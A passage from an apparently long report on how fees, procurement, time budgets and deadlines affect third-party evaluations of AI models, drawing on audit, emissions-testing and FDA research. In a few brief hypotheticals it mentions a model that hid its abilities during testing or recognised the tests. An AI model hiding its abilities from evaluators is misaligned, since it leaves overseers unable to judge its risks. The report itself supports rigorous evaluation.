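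Clients often refused to pay these extra bills, and some board members feared that auditors would then do less work rather than give up the client. The interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. They don't necessarily contradict Barua and colleagues, because an auditor may cut its opening offer by 20% and still charge at least the normal fee in the end.

### Do discounts harm quality?

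There is little evidence that discounted fees lead to worse audits. Barua and colleagues estimated what each new auditor would have charged for a full year and looked for signs of poor work where the fee was unusually low. They checked later corrections to the accounts, warnings that a company might fail, reports of weak internal controls, and accruals, which are accounting entries that managers can use to make profits look better. They found no sign of worse audits on any of these measures. They mention one study from China in which discounts were associated with more penalties for bad audits and more manipulation of profits, but only when the individual accountants who signed the audit had also changed.

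*Audit fee lowballing* (Cho, Kwon and Krishnan, 2021) looked only at discounts of at least 30%. Auditors who had given such discounts raised their audit fees faster than others in later years, but the quality of their work did not fall significantly as they recovered the money. The study found no sign that they recovered it by selling the client other services, which the American stock-market regulator had feared. The measurement problem may affect this study too, since a fee for part of a year would look like a discount and the next full fee like a recovery.

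The auditors' experience may matter more than a discount. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, audit partners who know an industry well charge less at first because they work efficiently, don't raise their fees steeply afterwards, and do better audits. Less experienced partners often bid low and then raise their fees a lot, which could harm quality. So a buyer should check who will do the work and whether they have tested similar models.

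These results are only mildly reassuring for AI. Some of the board members Goddard and Schmidt interviewed relied on regulation to keep audit quality high enough. AI assessors have no comparable rules, so they could leave out much more work when an engagement loses money.

Buyers can protect themselves by asking bidders to price several engagements at once. In the earlier example, they would compare totals of $2,152,000 instead of first fees of $487,000, and the winner couldn't raise its prices later. Most of the experts GAO consulted favoured agreements of three to five years. For AI, a shorter agreement with fixed daily rates is probably more realistic, because nobody knows how much work a model released in 2029 will need.

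An older Florida law, available from the Florida Senate, served the same purpose by requiring auditors on some contracts to disclose any limit on current or future fees and any work at unusual rates. A buyer of an AI assessment could likewise ask whether the price covers the full cost and, if not, who is paying the rest.

### Florida's city audits

Until 1993, a Florida rule kept prices out of the early stages of choosing a municipal auditor, so firms had to compete on their qualifications first. Hackenbrack, Jensen and Payne (2000) studied this kind of rule in *The effect of a bidding restriction on the audit services market*. *The introduction of price competition in a municipal audit market* (2005) reports that after Florida dropped its rule, fees fell and much of the work moved from the six largest accounting firms to smaller firms already established in the municipal market.

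The study's interpretation is that the cities got good audits for less money. The study infers quality from experience, so this depends on whether experience with municipal audits makes for better work. *Auditor specialization, perceived audit quality, and audit fees*, which surveyed 241 finance directors in Florida's local governments, gives that interpretation some support. The directors tended to think more highly of specialised auditors, who didn't charge more. The largest firms did charge more, but the directors didn't consistently rate them as better.

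Florida's current law, *F.S. 218.391* (2026), requires a committee to consider the ability and experience of the auditor's staff and whether the firm can provide the required services, so price alone doesn't decide the choice. Florida's cities could also choose among established firms with a record in municipal audits. Buyers of AI evaluations usually have little such record to judge by, which makes price competition riskier.

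### Competition to please the customer

Unlike a city, which has no obvious reason to want a bad audit, a car owner usually wants the car to pass its emissions test however much it pollutes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition therefore gave testers a reason to be lenient, even though leniency was illegal and increased air pollution.

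Bennett and colleagues argue that testers are especially likely to compete by being lenient when the law restricts competition on price. A garage that can't attract drivers with a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. A minimum fee for AI assessors could have the same effect if developers still chose their own assessors. The Gujarat reform avoided this problem, despite its fixed fee, because plants couldn't choose their auditors.

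The effect of more competition depends on what the buyer wants. More bidders will help a government that wants to find flaws, as long as it can recognise good work. They will also make it easier for a developer that mainly wants a clean report before a launch to find an assessor who will write one. Most developers probably want both an accurate answer and a quick release, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to them.

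### Competition among AI assessors

Two British contracts from 2025 suggest that AI assessors compete for some kinds of work but not others. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired Rethink Priorities UK to help the AI Security Institute (AISI) with research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous AI. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value, meaning wider benefits to society, for 10%.

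With those weights and the price formula above, Bid B would lead Bid A by six points before social value, so A would need to score more than 60 points higher on social value to win. The department first estimated the contract at £2.5 million and finally valued it at £5 million, so cost was not its only concern, though the scope may also have grown. The losing prices are not public, so we cannot tell how hard the 18 bidders competed on price.

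In October, the department commissioned a review of the institute's methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a single bid, from the French non-profit SaferAI, which won the contract for £63,542.92. The department did not hold an open competition, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons". Many organisations can do research on AI risks, but a buyer may find only one suitable assessor for specialised work. Perhaps few of the 18 bidders in July could have tested an unreleased model from start to finish.

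The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened a larger tender that summer. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives its value as €9,080,000, an average of about €1.5 million for each of its six parts. Bids were due on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Five of the parts cover one risk each: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. The sixth pays for software and computing infrastructure to test AI agents.

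The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires contractors for the five risks to run workshops, build private tests for the Commission and write a standard procedure for using them. They must also brief the Commission on new developments and, on request, carry out attacks on safeguards or studies with human participants. Dividing the tender by risk lets a biology specialist bid without knowing about hacking, but it probably leaves fewer credible bidders for each part. The work on request is hard to price because nobody knows in advance how much the Commission will need. A low daily rate may still lead to a large bill if the assessor works slowly.

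Public buyers in the EU often give quality most of the weight. A 2026 tender on TED, the EU's procurement website, gave it 70%. A €60,000 contract listed by the Publications Office of the EU, for the consulting company KPMG to plan an authority to coordinate the EU's AI law, gave it 80%. With the price formula above and 70% on quality, a bid that scores ten points higher on quality than the cheapest bid can cost up to 30% more and still win. At 80%, it can cost up to 67% more. If the AI Office used weights in this range, an assessor with a clearly better plan could win without matching the lowest price.

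Large competitions also use up scarce labour, since only a few hundred people work in the field. If 18 assessors each spend ten staff-days on a proposal, they use 180 staff-days, worth $270,000 at the example's rate. That is 40% of the cost of the evaluation, and 17 of the 18 get nothing for it. A buyer should probably ask for short outlines first, then invite three or four assessors to write full proposals.

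Developers publish little about how they choose assessors, so it is hard to tell whether price matters to them. Some of the best-known assessors don't compete on price. METR, for example, charges nothing for its risk assessments, so a commercial firm can't undercut it. A bid of zero would also break the usual price formula, because every other bidder would score zero on price. A company with patient investors, or one that hopes to sell the developer other services, could also bid well below cost.

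When there are few bidders, a government or fund could announce a fixed budget, such as $600,000, and ask each assessor what it would do with the money. The assessors would then compete on the work they offer. A buyer that wants to find flaws runs little risk of the leniency seen in emissions testing, but it still has to judge whether an offer of 300 staff-days is worth more than 200 from a better team.

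A paid trial could help with that judgement. The buyer hides some known flaws in a model and gives two finalists ten staff-days each to find them, at a total cost of $30,000. Suppose one assessor has a 4% chance per staff-day of finding any given flaw and the other has an 8% chance. With five hidden flaws, they would find about 1.7 and 2.8 on average, so the weaker assessor could easily win by luck. With 20 flaws, the averages would be 6.7 and 11.3, and the better assessor would usually find more. Building such a model takes work, but the buyer can reuse it for several selections if the bidders keep the flaws secret.

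## Setting the fee and the planned hours

After choosing an assessor, the buyer agrees on a fee with them. The assessor then uses the fee to plan how many staff-days each task gets and who will do it. If the buyer presses for a lower fee, the assessor may plan fewer hours rather than do the same work for less money. Staff who are short of hours may then take shortcuts, which may cause them to miss a serious problem. No comparable study of AI assessors is known, so the evidence on each of these steps comes from financial audits.

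### What the fee covers

The standard model of audit fees comes from Dan Simunic's *The Pricing of Audit Services* (1980). In simplified form it is

fee = (unit cost × quantity of work) + (chance of a failure × loss if it happens)

The unit cost includes a normal profit. The loss is mainly what an auditor would have to pay if investors sued it over accounts it had wrongly approved. In the worked example, the first part of the fee is $667,000. If the assessor saw a 2% chance of a failure that would cost it $2 million in claims and lost business, it would have to add $40,000 to the fee.

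A fee may be low because the assessor is efficient or because it plans to do too little. In Simunic's model, it may also be low because the job is simple or because the assessor runs little risk of having to pay for a mistake. The buyer can't tell which from the fee alone, so it has to ask about the planned hours too.

The two parts of the fee also affect each other. More work makes a failure less likely, so an auditor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to plan extra hours even if the client doesn't want them. AI assessors probably have less to fear, because hardly anyone has sued one and a flaw that an assessor misses may never come to light.

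Counting hours isn't enough either, because an auditor can save money by assigning cheaper staff. If junior staff at $900 a day replaced $1,500-a-day staff for half the work in the example, the cost would fall by $72,000, but the plan would still show 240 staff-days.

### Planning under fee pressure

Experiments are a good way to study planning because the researcher decides who faces fee pressure. In *The Effects of Fee Pressure and Client Risk on Audit Seniors' Time Budget Decisions* (1999), Richard Houston gave audit seniors, who run an audit from day to day, a case about a client and asked them to set the time budget. He varied the client's risk and whether the fee was under pressure. Seniors normally plan more hours for a riskier client, but those under fee pressure responded less to the higher risk.

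So fee pressure may do the most harm where the client is most likely to have a problem. Suppose an assessor of an AI model learns that an earlier version hid its abilities during testing. The assessor might add 40 staff-days to look for the same behaviour if the fee is flexible, but only ten if it is fixed. For a harmless model, the budget would be about right in both cases.

An auditor's boss can also apply pressure. Bierstaker and Wright (2001) varied both fee pressure and pressure from the partner in charge of the audit, and found that auditors planned less work under such pressure. An assessor's managers can therefore worsen the effect of a low fee by praising teams that finish cheaply. They might also be able to protect the planned work, though probably not for long if every engagement loses money.

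These experiments used invented clients, and participants faced no lawsuits or job losses over a bad plan. In a real firm, a manager might also correct a senior's budget before the work began. The results are good evidence that fee pressure can change a plan, but they don't measure how many real errors auditors miss because of it.

### Working to a tight time budget

Time budget pressure is the strain of having too few budgeted hours for a task. It differs from deadline pressure, which comes from a fixed end date and can occur even when there are plenty of paid hours.

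*Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) found that dysfunctional behaviour among practising auditors, such as signing off a step without properly completing it, became sharply more frequent as they came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. If AI assessors behave similarly, a 10% cut may do little damage when the budget is generous but a lot when it is already tight.

Otley and Pierce also found that a budget's attainability was affected by the client's expectations about the fee, the audit programme, and how far the audit seniors took part in setting the budget. An AI assessor can act on the last of these at almost no cost by letting the person who will lead the testing estimate the staff-days before anyone agrees on a price.

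Auditors take some shortcuts more readily than others. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004) ran an experiment on two of them, accepting doubtful evidence and testing only part of a chosen sample. Time budget pressure made auditors more willing to accept doubtful evidence whatever the risk of an error in the accounts. They were more strategic about samples, which they tended to cut short when the risk was low.

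Both shortcuts are easy to take in an AI evaluation. A tester short of time might accept doubtful evidence by blaming a strange result on a software fault without checking. Or a reviewer assigned 60 randomly chosen transcripts might stop at 40. By the rule of three, stopping early raises the share of runs that could still contain a problem from 5% to 7.5%. If the report still lists 60 transcripts, the reader will be more confident than the work justifies.

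Conscientious staff may instead finish the job in unpaid hours and not record them. That protects the current evaluation but makes the records too low to plan the next one. If a team records 130 staff-days for work that took 180, the next budget will probably start from 130. The assessor may not notice the mistake until its staff are exhausted or begin to leave.

### Do fewer hours mean worse audits?

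Few countries make auditors disclose their hours, so much of the best evidence comes from Greece and South Korea. Caramanis and Lennox (2008), in *Audit effort and earnings management*, studied the hours auditors worked on 9,738 Greek audits between 1994 and 2002. They judged audit quality by the client's abnormal (or discretionary) accruals, which are the difference between its actual accruals and the level predicted from figures such as sales and fixed assets. Researchers treat abnormal accruals as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profit.

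In audits with fewer hours, abnormal accruals raised reported profit more often and by larger amounts, and companies were more likely to push their earnings up to avoid reporting a loss. *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours*, which uses Italian data, similarly found lower abnormal accruals in audits with more hours.

According to *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (Kim and Jeong, 2022), an older American study measured audit quality using a Texas education agency's reviews of auditors' work from 1984 to 1989, rather than accruals, and found that quality improved with the hours spent (Deis and Giroux, 1992). Reviews of the audit itself are closer to what a buyer of AI evaluations cares about than a statistical estimate of what the client's managers did.

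These studies agree that more hours go with better audits, but they don't show how many hours are enough. An extra day probably improves a neglected audit more than a thorough one. Kim and Jeong describe a Korean study by Shin and Jeong (2017) that found roughly this pattern. More hours went with lower discretionary accruals at companies whose audits had fallen short of a recommended number of hours, but the relationship wasn't significant at companies already above that number.

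### Low fees

Studies of fees first estimate what each company would normally pay, given its size, complexity and risk. The abnormal fee is the actual fee minus this estimate. A negative abnormal fee may reflect fee pressure, but it may also reflect an efficient auditor or a client that is easier to audit than these factors suggest.

*Fee Pressure and Audit Quality* (Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li, 2014) found that during the financial crisis, when many companies were trying to cut costs, fee pressure was associated with more misstatements in the accounts for 2008. A misstatement is a more direct sign of a missed problem than abnormal accruals, because it is an error that the auditor let through.

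An auditor under fee pressure may also try to earn more from other services. Beardsley, Lassila and Omer examined 561 American audit offices from 2004 to 2013, as Roddel (2018) reports in *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*. Offices under fee pressure appeared to focus more on other services, such as consulting, and when they did, more of their clients' accounts contained misstatements. An AI assessor might similarly move its best people from a badly paid evaluation to a well-paid consulting project.

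Staff quality may also explain a result from Korea, where companies disclose both the fee and the hours. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Behrend, Khan and colleagues, 2020) used data from 2003 to 2012 to estimate the normal fee given the hours worked. Companies that paid unusually little had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which managers often have an incentive to do. This was true whether the auditor had worked more or fewer hours than expected.

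Behrend and colleagues suspect that auditors responded to low fees by sending less experienced people, but they couldn't check, because Korean companies didn't disclose the mix of staff until 2014. If that suspicion is right, a buyer who fixes the number of staff-days but negotiates a low fee may still get a worse evaluation.

In Korea, managers chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, and the audit committee only had to approve their decision afterwards. Companies paid less than 30% of what comparable American companies did, and lawsuits against auditors were rare. Under those conditions, price could affect quality more than it would in the United States. The market for AI assessments is similar in that developers often choose the assessor and nobody systematically checks its work.

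### High fees

High fees do not always come with better audits. *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, a German study by Krauß, Pronobis and Zülch, examined 2,334 annual audits of listed companies from 2005 to 2010. Unusually high fees went with lower quality, measured by discretionary accruals, restatements (later corrections to the accounts) and how often companies met or just beat forecasts. Unusually low fees mostly had no significant link with accruals, but they did go with more restatements and with narrowly meeting or beating forecasts.

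Krauß and colleagues think a very profitable client can make an auditor too willing to please. They cite an estimate that Enron's audit fee in 2000 was two and a half times the normal amount. In DeAngelo's terms, the extra money might raise the chance of finding a problem but lower the chance of reporting it. The link in Germany appeared in 2005–2007 but not in 2008–2010, after the country had strengthened its supervision of accounts and auditors. This is only preliminary evidence that stronger supervision solved the problem, because the financial crisis also happened in the later period.

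Earlier studies disagree about how both high and low fees relate to audit quality. Krauß and colleagues review ten studies, nine of them American. High fees went with better audits in some, and with worse audits or no difference in others. One likely reason is that some auditors earn a high fee by working more, while others charge more for the same work. A Korean study by Lee and Choi, *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality*, supports this explanation. The link between high fees and poor accounts disappeared when they estimated abnormal fees using the auditors' hours and hourly rates.

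An auditor's usual prices may indicate the quality of its work better than its fee for one job. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (Moon et al., 2018) split unusually high American audit fees into the part an auditor charges all its clients and the part specific to one engagement. Auditors that generally charged more did better audits on average, but an extra premium on one engagement did not bring a better audit. *Is It Worth It?* (Decker, 2021) explains that such a premium may only compensate the auditor for a difficult client. It may also result from how well each side negotiated.

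A buyer of AI evaluations could therefore have good reason to pay more for a better assessor. Paying the same assessor more without asking for more staff-days or more experienced people is less likely to help. Paying far above the normal rate may also give the assessor a reason to please the developer.

### Why the outcome studies can mislead

Outside the experiments, nobody assigned the fees or hours at random, so something else may explain the results. Suppose that 100 companies are healthy and 100 are struggling, and that 20% of the healthy companies and 60% of the struggling ones insist on paying a low fee. Suppose also that 5% of the healthy companies and 15% of the struggling ones misstate their accounts, whatever they pay.

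| | Healthy companies | Struggling companies | Expected misstatements | Misstatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fee | 20 | 60 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Normal fee | 80 | 40 | 10 | 8.3% |

Companies with low fees misstate their accounts 50% more often, even though the fee has no effect. Researchers try to remove such differences by comparing companies with similar debts, profits and growth, but they can't measure every difference. This is a particular worry for the 2008 result, because a company in trouble during a financial crisis had reasons both to push for a lower audit fee and to hide bad news.

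A simple comparison may also understate the benefit of extra hours, because auditors spend longer on messy accounts and keep working when they find something suspicious. Caramanis and Lennox's result held after a statistical correction for hours and earnings influencing each other, which makes it more convincing, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

The measures of audit quality are also imperfect. Discretionary accruals are the part of a company's accruals that a formula doesn't explain, and a fast-growing company may have large ones for legitimate reasons. A restatement happens only when somebody finds an error, so stricter inspections can lead to more restatements even while audits are improving.

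Even so, the planning experiments, the surveys of time pressure and most of the studies of hours have similar findings despite their different weaknesses, so it is reasonable to expect that a large cut in an AI assessor's paid hours would harm the assessment. The evidence on fees is weaker and varies with what the money pays for.

### South Korea's standard hours

If too few hours lead to bad audits, a regulator could require more hours. South Korea did so after an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo in 2015. In 2019 its institute of accountants announced standard audit hours for 11 groups of companies, based on factors such as size, complexity and whether they were listed. The smallest companies were exempt. Auditors could not plan fewer hours than the year before, and in the first year the rule limited increases to 50% for the largest companies and 30% for the rest.

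Auditors' total hours rose by an average of 14% in the first year in the part of Kim and Jeong's sample for which they analysed hours. The Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act* (2022) reports that the average fee at listed companies rose by 82% from 2017 to 2020. The same reform introduced periods in which companies could not choose their own auditor, so the standard hours account for only part of the increase in fees.

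Whether audits got better is less clear. Kim and Jeong compared 2018 with 2019 and found that discretionary accruals fell by about 1.1% of a company's assets, against an average of 7.7%. But the rule affected most listed companies at the same time, so the study had no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison. Something else that changed in 2019 could have caused the fall.

In Kim and Jeong's data, accruals grew at 984 companies and shrank at 952. The average still improved because the decreases were larger than the increases. To test whether extra hours were responsible, they looked only at the 952 companies that had improved, and found that larger increases in hours went with larger improvements. But hours may have risen just as much at the companies that got worse, in which case the extra hours would explain very little.

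In Kim and Jeong's study, extra hours seemed to help more when auditors did a larger share of the work in reviews during the year instead of at the end. Giving senior auditors a larger share of the work made no clear difference. Kim and Jeong suggest that firms short of people may have brought in senior staff with little recent auditing experience. A sudden rule for AI assessors could cause the same problem because the field is so small.

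A minimum can also become a target. From 2011 to 2014 the Korean institute published recommended audit hours but set no penalties. Shin and Jeong report that auditors gradually moved towards the recommendation. Those who had been working more hours than recommended cut them every year, so the recommendation may have weakened some of the most thorough audits. The 2019 rule was meant to prevent this by barring planned hours below the previous year's.

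People may also work the required hours without looking any harder. The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* (2023) describes a Korean Accounting Association study that found signs of better quality after the reform. But the link between an auditor's hours and the number of corrections it made to the accounts weakened. An expert quoted in the article warned that the rule removed the incentive to compete on quality and should have an expiry date.

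The standard also has to change as technology does. *Assessing the Appropriateness of the Standard Audit Hour Model* reports concerns that the formula is complicated and some of its adjustments are hard to justify. For the three years from 2025, the institute allowed fewer hours for companies with good governance or audits that use digital tools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology* (2024). An AI assessor that uses software to read transcripts would need a similar reduction, or a fixed minimum would reward it for working slowly.

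The rule has not ended fee pressure either. The Asia Business Daily's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies* reports that by June 2026 fees at listed companies were falling again, and the financial regulator threatened to inspect auditors whose fees fell without good reason. The regulator also told accounting firms to keep reliable records of their actual hours, without which a legal minimum is of little use, since staff could record the required hours without working them.

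### China's minimum fees

China regulated audit fees instead. From 1989 its finance ministry banned auditors from winning clients with discounts. In 2010 it tightened control of fees, and in 2011 it declared invalid any bid below 75% of the local government's price. It abolished the minimum from January 2015. *Sustainable Development of Audit Market* (2022) describes this history.

*Two Essays on Auditing in China* (Zhao, 2019) compares how the 2010 fee rule affected small and large audit firms. Fees and audit quality rose more at small firms than at large ones, and the difference was greatest where the legal system was weak. This makes sense if small firms had been charging too little to do proper work and had little reason to fear being sued. The result held for several measures of quality, though other reforms in the same period make it harder to isolate the rule's effect.

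*Sustainable Development of Audit Market* found no loss of quality among auditors that specialised in one industry after the minimum fee ended. In less developed parts of the country, their fees fell below those of other auditors, but the study found no reduction in effort. In more developed areas, they lost the premium they had been charging. The specialists could probably afford lower prices because they had many similar clients and could reuse what they had learned.

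However, the measure of effort is weak. Chinese auditors don't publish their hours, so the study used the number of days between the end of the financial year and the audit report. A team may take a long time because it is thorough or because it is waiting for documents. The results also concern specialists, and a small general firm with no savings to pass on might have responded to lower prices by doing less work.

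The two studies are compatible. A minimum fee may help when auditors charge too little to cover the work and nobody else checks the work, but it also stops efficient auditors from passing on their savings. Suppliers of AI assessments include both small organisations that could be pushed into charging too little and established ones that can reuse expensive tasks.

A fee floor for AI would also need a credible normal price, which nobody has. In the worked example, the cost could rise by 30% if the developer replaced the model, and fall by a quarter the second time the assessor did the job. As in Gujarat, a higher fee would not guarantee honest work unless somebody checked the work.

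Minimum hours at least concern the work, but a number fixed by law would go out of date within a year or two. For now, a better rule would require assessors to disclose their planned hours, actual hours and mix of staff. That would leave prices unregulated and, after some years, give researchers the kind of data they now have only for accountants. The rule would work badly if assessors expected to be punished for reporting low hours, since they could then report more.

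### The example with a $500,000 cap

Suppose the buyer caps the fee for the worked example at $500,000. The cap removes $167,000, or 25%, of the original budget.

If the fee is cut by 25% and everything except staff time stays the same, the assessor has to save the whole amount on staff, at $1,500 a day. That removes about 111 of the 240 staff-days, or 46%. If the assessor gives up the $87,000 contingency first, it still has to save $80,000, which removes about 53 staff-days, or 22%.

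The effect on the actual testing is larger still. Scoping, running the tests and writing the report take 65 of the 240 staff-days, and these are hard to shorten. The remaining 175 are for building tasks, elicitation and reading transcripts. If the assessor takes all the lost days from these three tasks, it has the following left:

| How the assessor meets the cap | Total staff-days | Days for building, elicitation and reading | Contingency | Chance of finding the flaw |
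|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 240 | 175 | $87,000 | 62% |
| Cuts only staff time | 129 | 64 | $87,000 | 29% |
| Keeps a 15% contingency, then cuts staff time | 143 | 78 | $65,000 | 35% |
| Cuts every line by 25% | 180 | 115 | $65,000 | 47% |
| Gives up the contingency first, then cuts staff time | 187 | 122 | $0 | 49% |

The last column assumes a subtle flaw that the team has a 1% chance of finding on each day of elicitation or reading. Those two activities take 95 days in the original budget. The table reduces them in proportion to the days left for all three activities and leaves out the effect of fewer runs or worse tasks. The percentages depend on these assumptions, but they illustrate how a 25% cut in the fee could halve the chance of finding a problem.

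Giving up the contingency leaves the assessor with no money for unexpected work, though it looks like the best choice in the table if nothing goes wrong. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the extra work costs $175,000, as in the earlier example. If the team discovers in week six that the model seems to recognise the tests, another 20 staff-days to investigate would cost $30,000. Houston's result suggests that fee pressure tends to discourage this sort of response to risk.

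The assessor could instead agree with the buyer to do a smaller job. Halving the model runs to 1,500 saves $60,000, and dropping the human baselines saves another $30,000. The assessor still has to cut about 37 staff-days to stay below the cap and keep a 15% contingency. Reading half as many transcripts takes about 22 fewer days, so the assessor has to cut about 15 of the 130 days for building and elicitation.

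Under this plan, the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 1,000 falls from 95% to 78%, and readers can't compare the model's performance with a human expert's. But the team still has enough time to do the remaining work properly, and it can state in the report what it left out. I expect this to do less harm than keeping the original scope and hoping that 129 staff-days will be enough.

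The cap might also be reasonable. An assessor that has done the job before could complete the whole original plan for $500,000 by reusing the tasks and human baselines. Any other assessor should give the buyer a list of the work it has dropped to meet the cap.

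## Setting the deadline

An assessor with the full $667,000 can still run out of time. More money eases a tight time budget but helps less with a fixed end date, because much of an evaluation has to happen in sequence. The team can't run tasks it hasn't built or read transcripts of runs that haven't finished.

In the worked example, six people do 240 staff-days of work in 40 working days, or eight weeks. Suppose a larger team could share out the 175 staff-days of building, elicitation and reading, but couldn't speed up the scoping, the test runs or the report, which take about 10.8 working days. With *n* people, the evaluation takes

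working days = 10.8 + 175/*n*

The table assumes that the buyer pays everyone for the whole period.

| Team | Working days | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people | 40 | $360,000 |
| 12 people | 25 | $458,000 |
| 24 people | 18 | $653,000 |

Doubling the team saves about 15 days for almost $100,000. Doubling it again saves another seven days for almost $200,000. No team, however large, can finish in under 11 days. These figures are optimistic because they depend on newcomers knowing what to do on their first day and on the assessor being able to find them at short notice in a field of a few hundred people.

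Long runs also limit how short the deadline can be. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark gives the model up to 72 hours per problem. A team that finds a fault in its harness after a full-length run needs another three days to repeat the run, however much it is willing to pay.

### Deadline pressure and budget pressure

In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget*, Kelly, Margheim and Pattison asked senior and staff auditors about pressure from deadlines and from time budgets. The seniors had faced deadline pressure more often in the past year, and most found it more stressful. The more junior staff had faced both about equally and found them equally stressful. Yet both groups associated tight budgets more strongly with lower audit quality, lower job satisfaction and unrecorded hours. One possible reason is that a firm can send more people when a deadline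 is close, but not when the budget is tight.

The survey measures auditors' beliefs about quality, which may be wrong. Pietsch and Messier (2017) cite a paper by Bennett and Hatfield that takes the opposite view, that deadlines may threaten audit quality more than budgets do.

*An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure* used invented cases to vary budget pressure and deadline pressure separately. Either one raised auditors' stress considerably, and adding the other raised it only a little more. But the two pressures had a cumulative effect on the study's measures of behaviour at work and, to a lesser extent, on thinking. A manager who judges a team's situation by its stress could therefore overlook the harm from adding a tight deadline to a tight budget.

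Time pressure also changes which tasks get done properly. In *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, Mocadlo (2016) had experienced auditors check that a company had recorded its sales correctly and analyse one of its estimates. The first task had a right answer, while the second needed judgement. Mocadlo gave some auditors less time than the two tasks should take and let all of them choose the order.

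The auditors tended to do the sales check first. Under time pressure, those who did so kept up the quality of the check but did worse on the estimate. Those who started with the estimate did worse on both tasks by about the same amount. Telling auditors that the estimate was risky made no clear difference to the order in which they did the tasks or to the quality of their work.

It is easy to check whether an AI assessor has completed 3,000 runs, but much harder to check whether someone read the transcripts carefully. A team near its deadline may therefore finish every run and skim the results. It could start reading when the first few hundred runs are ready, so that the judgement isn't all left to the final week.

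Advance warning may help too. Mocadlo describes a study by Low and Tan (2011) in which auditors who knew about the time pressure beforehand tended to do better, especially if they were instructed to develop alternative procedures. An assessor that learns in week one that it has five weeks instead of eight can drop a whole line of testing. If it learns this in week four, it has probably already spent much of its time building tasks it can't use.

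### Shorter deadlines for annual reports

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, created a natural experiment when it shortened the deadline for annual reports. Larger listed companies used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file a report with audited accounts. The SEC cut this to 75 days, and later to 60 for the largest.

Lambert, Jones and colleagues studied both deadline changes in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (2017), using data from companies' annual reports. They found that the new deadlines lowered earnings quality, meaning how far investors can rely on the reported profit, and interpreted this as a sign of worse audits. Earnings quality fell only where the auditor finished sooner than before. It fell more at the smaller affected companies, and more after the first change than after the second.

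Earnings quality did not fall at companies whose auditors already finished early, even though they faced the same new rule. That makes it more likely that the lost days caused the decline at the other companies. But companies that had been using most of the 90 days may already have had messier accounts or weaker finance departments. Their own accountants also had to work faster, so some of the extra errors may have come from the company and not the auditor.

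Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners about which parts of the work suffer. They named complicated valuations, such as pensions and derivatives, and resolving corrections the auditor wanted the company to make. In both cases the auditor has to wait for someone else, so extra staff can't help much. An AI assessor also has to wait for logs, accounts and answers from the developer's engineers.

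Other studies that Mocadlo reviewed found similar results. One found that companies subject to the shorter deadline became more likely to correct their accounts later, especially if their financial year ended in December, when auditors are busiest. Another found lower audit quality at companies that filed at or near their deadlines. The second result is weaker evidence, because a company in trouble often files late whatever its auditor does.

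*Unexpected Consequences* found that the new rules strained auditors' resources and also harmed smaller companies that kept their old deadline but whose auditors had many clients with the shorter one. It also notes that regulations in the same two years increased audit work, which may have caused some of the harm. AI assessors are few, and developers often release models within weeks of one another, so one developer's urgent request can take people away from another's evaluation.

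Announcing results early puts a different kind of pressure on an auditor. Most American listed companies publish their annual profit before the auditors have finished. *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections once the company had announced its profit. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit, took an active interest in accounting and kept in contact with the auditors. A developer that announces a launch date before it has the test results may put its assessor under the same pressure.

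### Drug reviews under the user-fee law

The best-known evidence on deadlines and safety comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was originally six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the standard deadline was shortened to ten months.

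The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. Missed deadlines were easy to count, but the harm from a careless approval might not be visible for years. Once an application was late, it no longer counted towards the target, so the FDA had less reason to hurry with it.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, relative to a common baseline. Its figures for priority drugs show that approvals cluster at six months.

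| Month of review | Before the law | Under the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The drop after the deadline was not entirely clear-cut, since the figures for months 7 and 9 were also high. The evidence from standard drugs is more convincing, because their peak moved from month 12 to month 10 after Congress changed the deadline.

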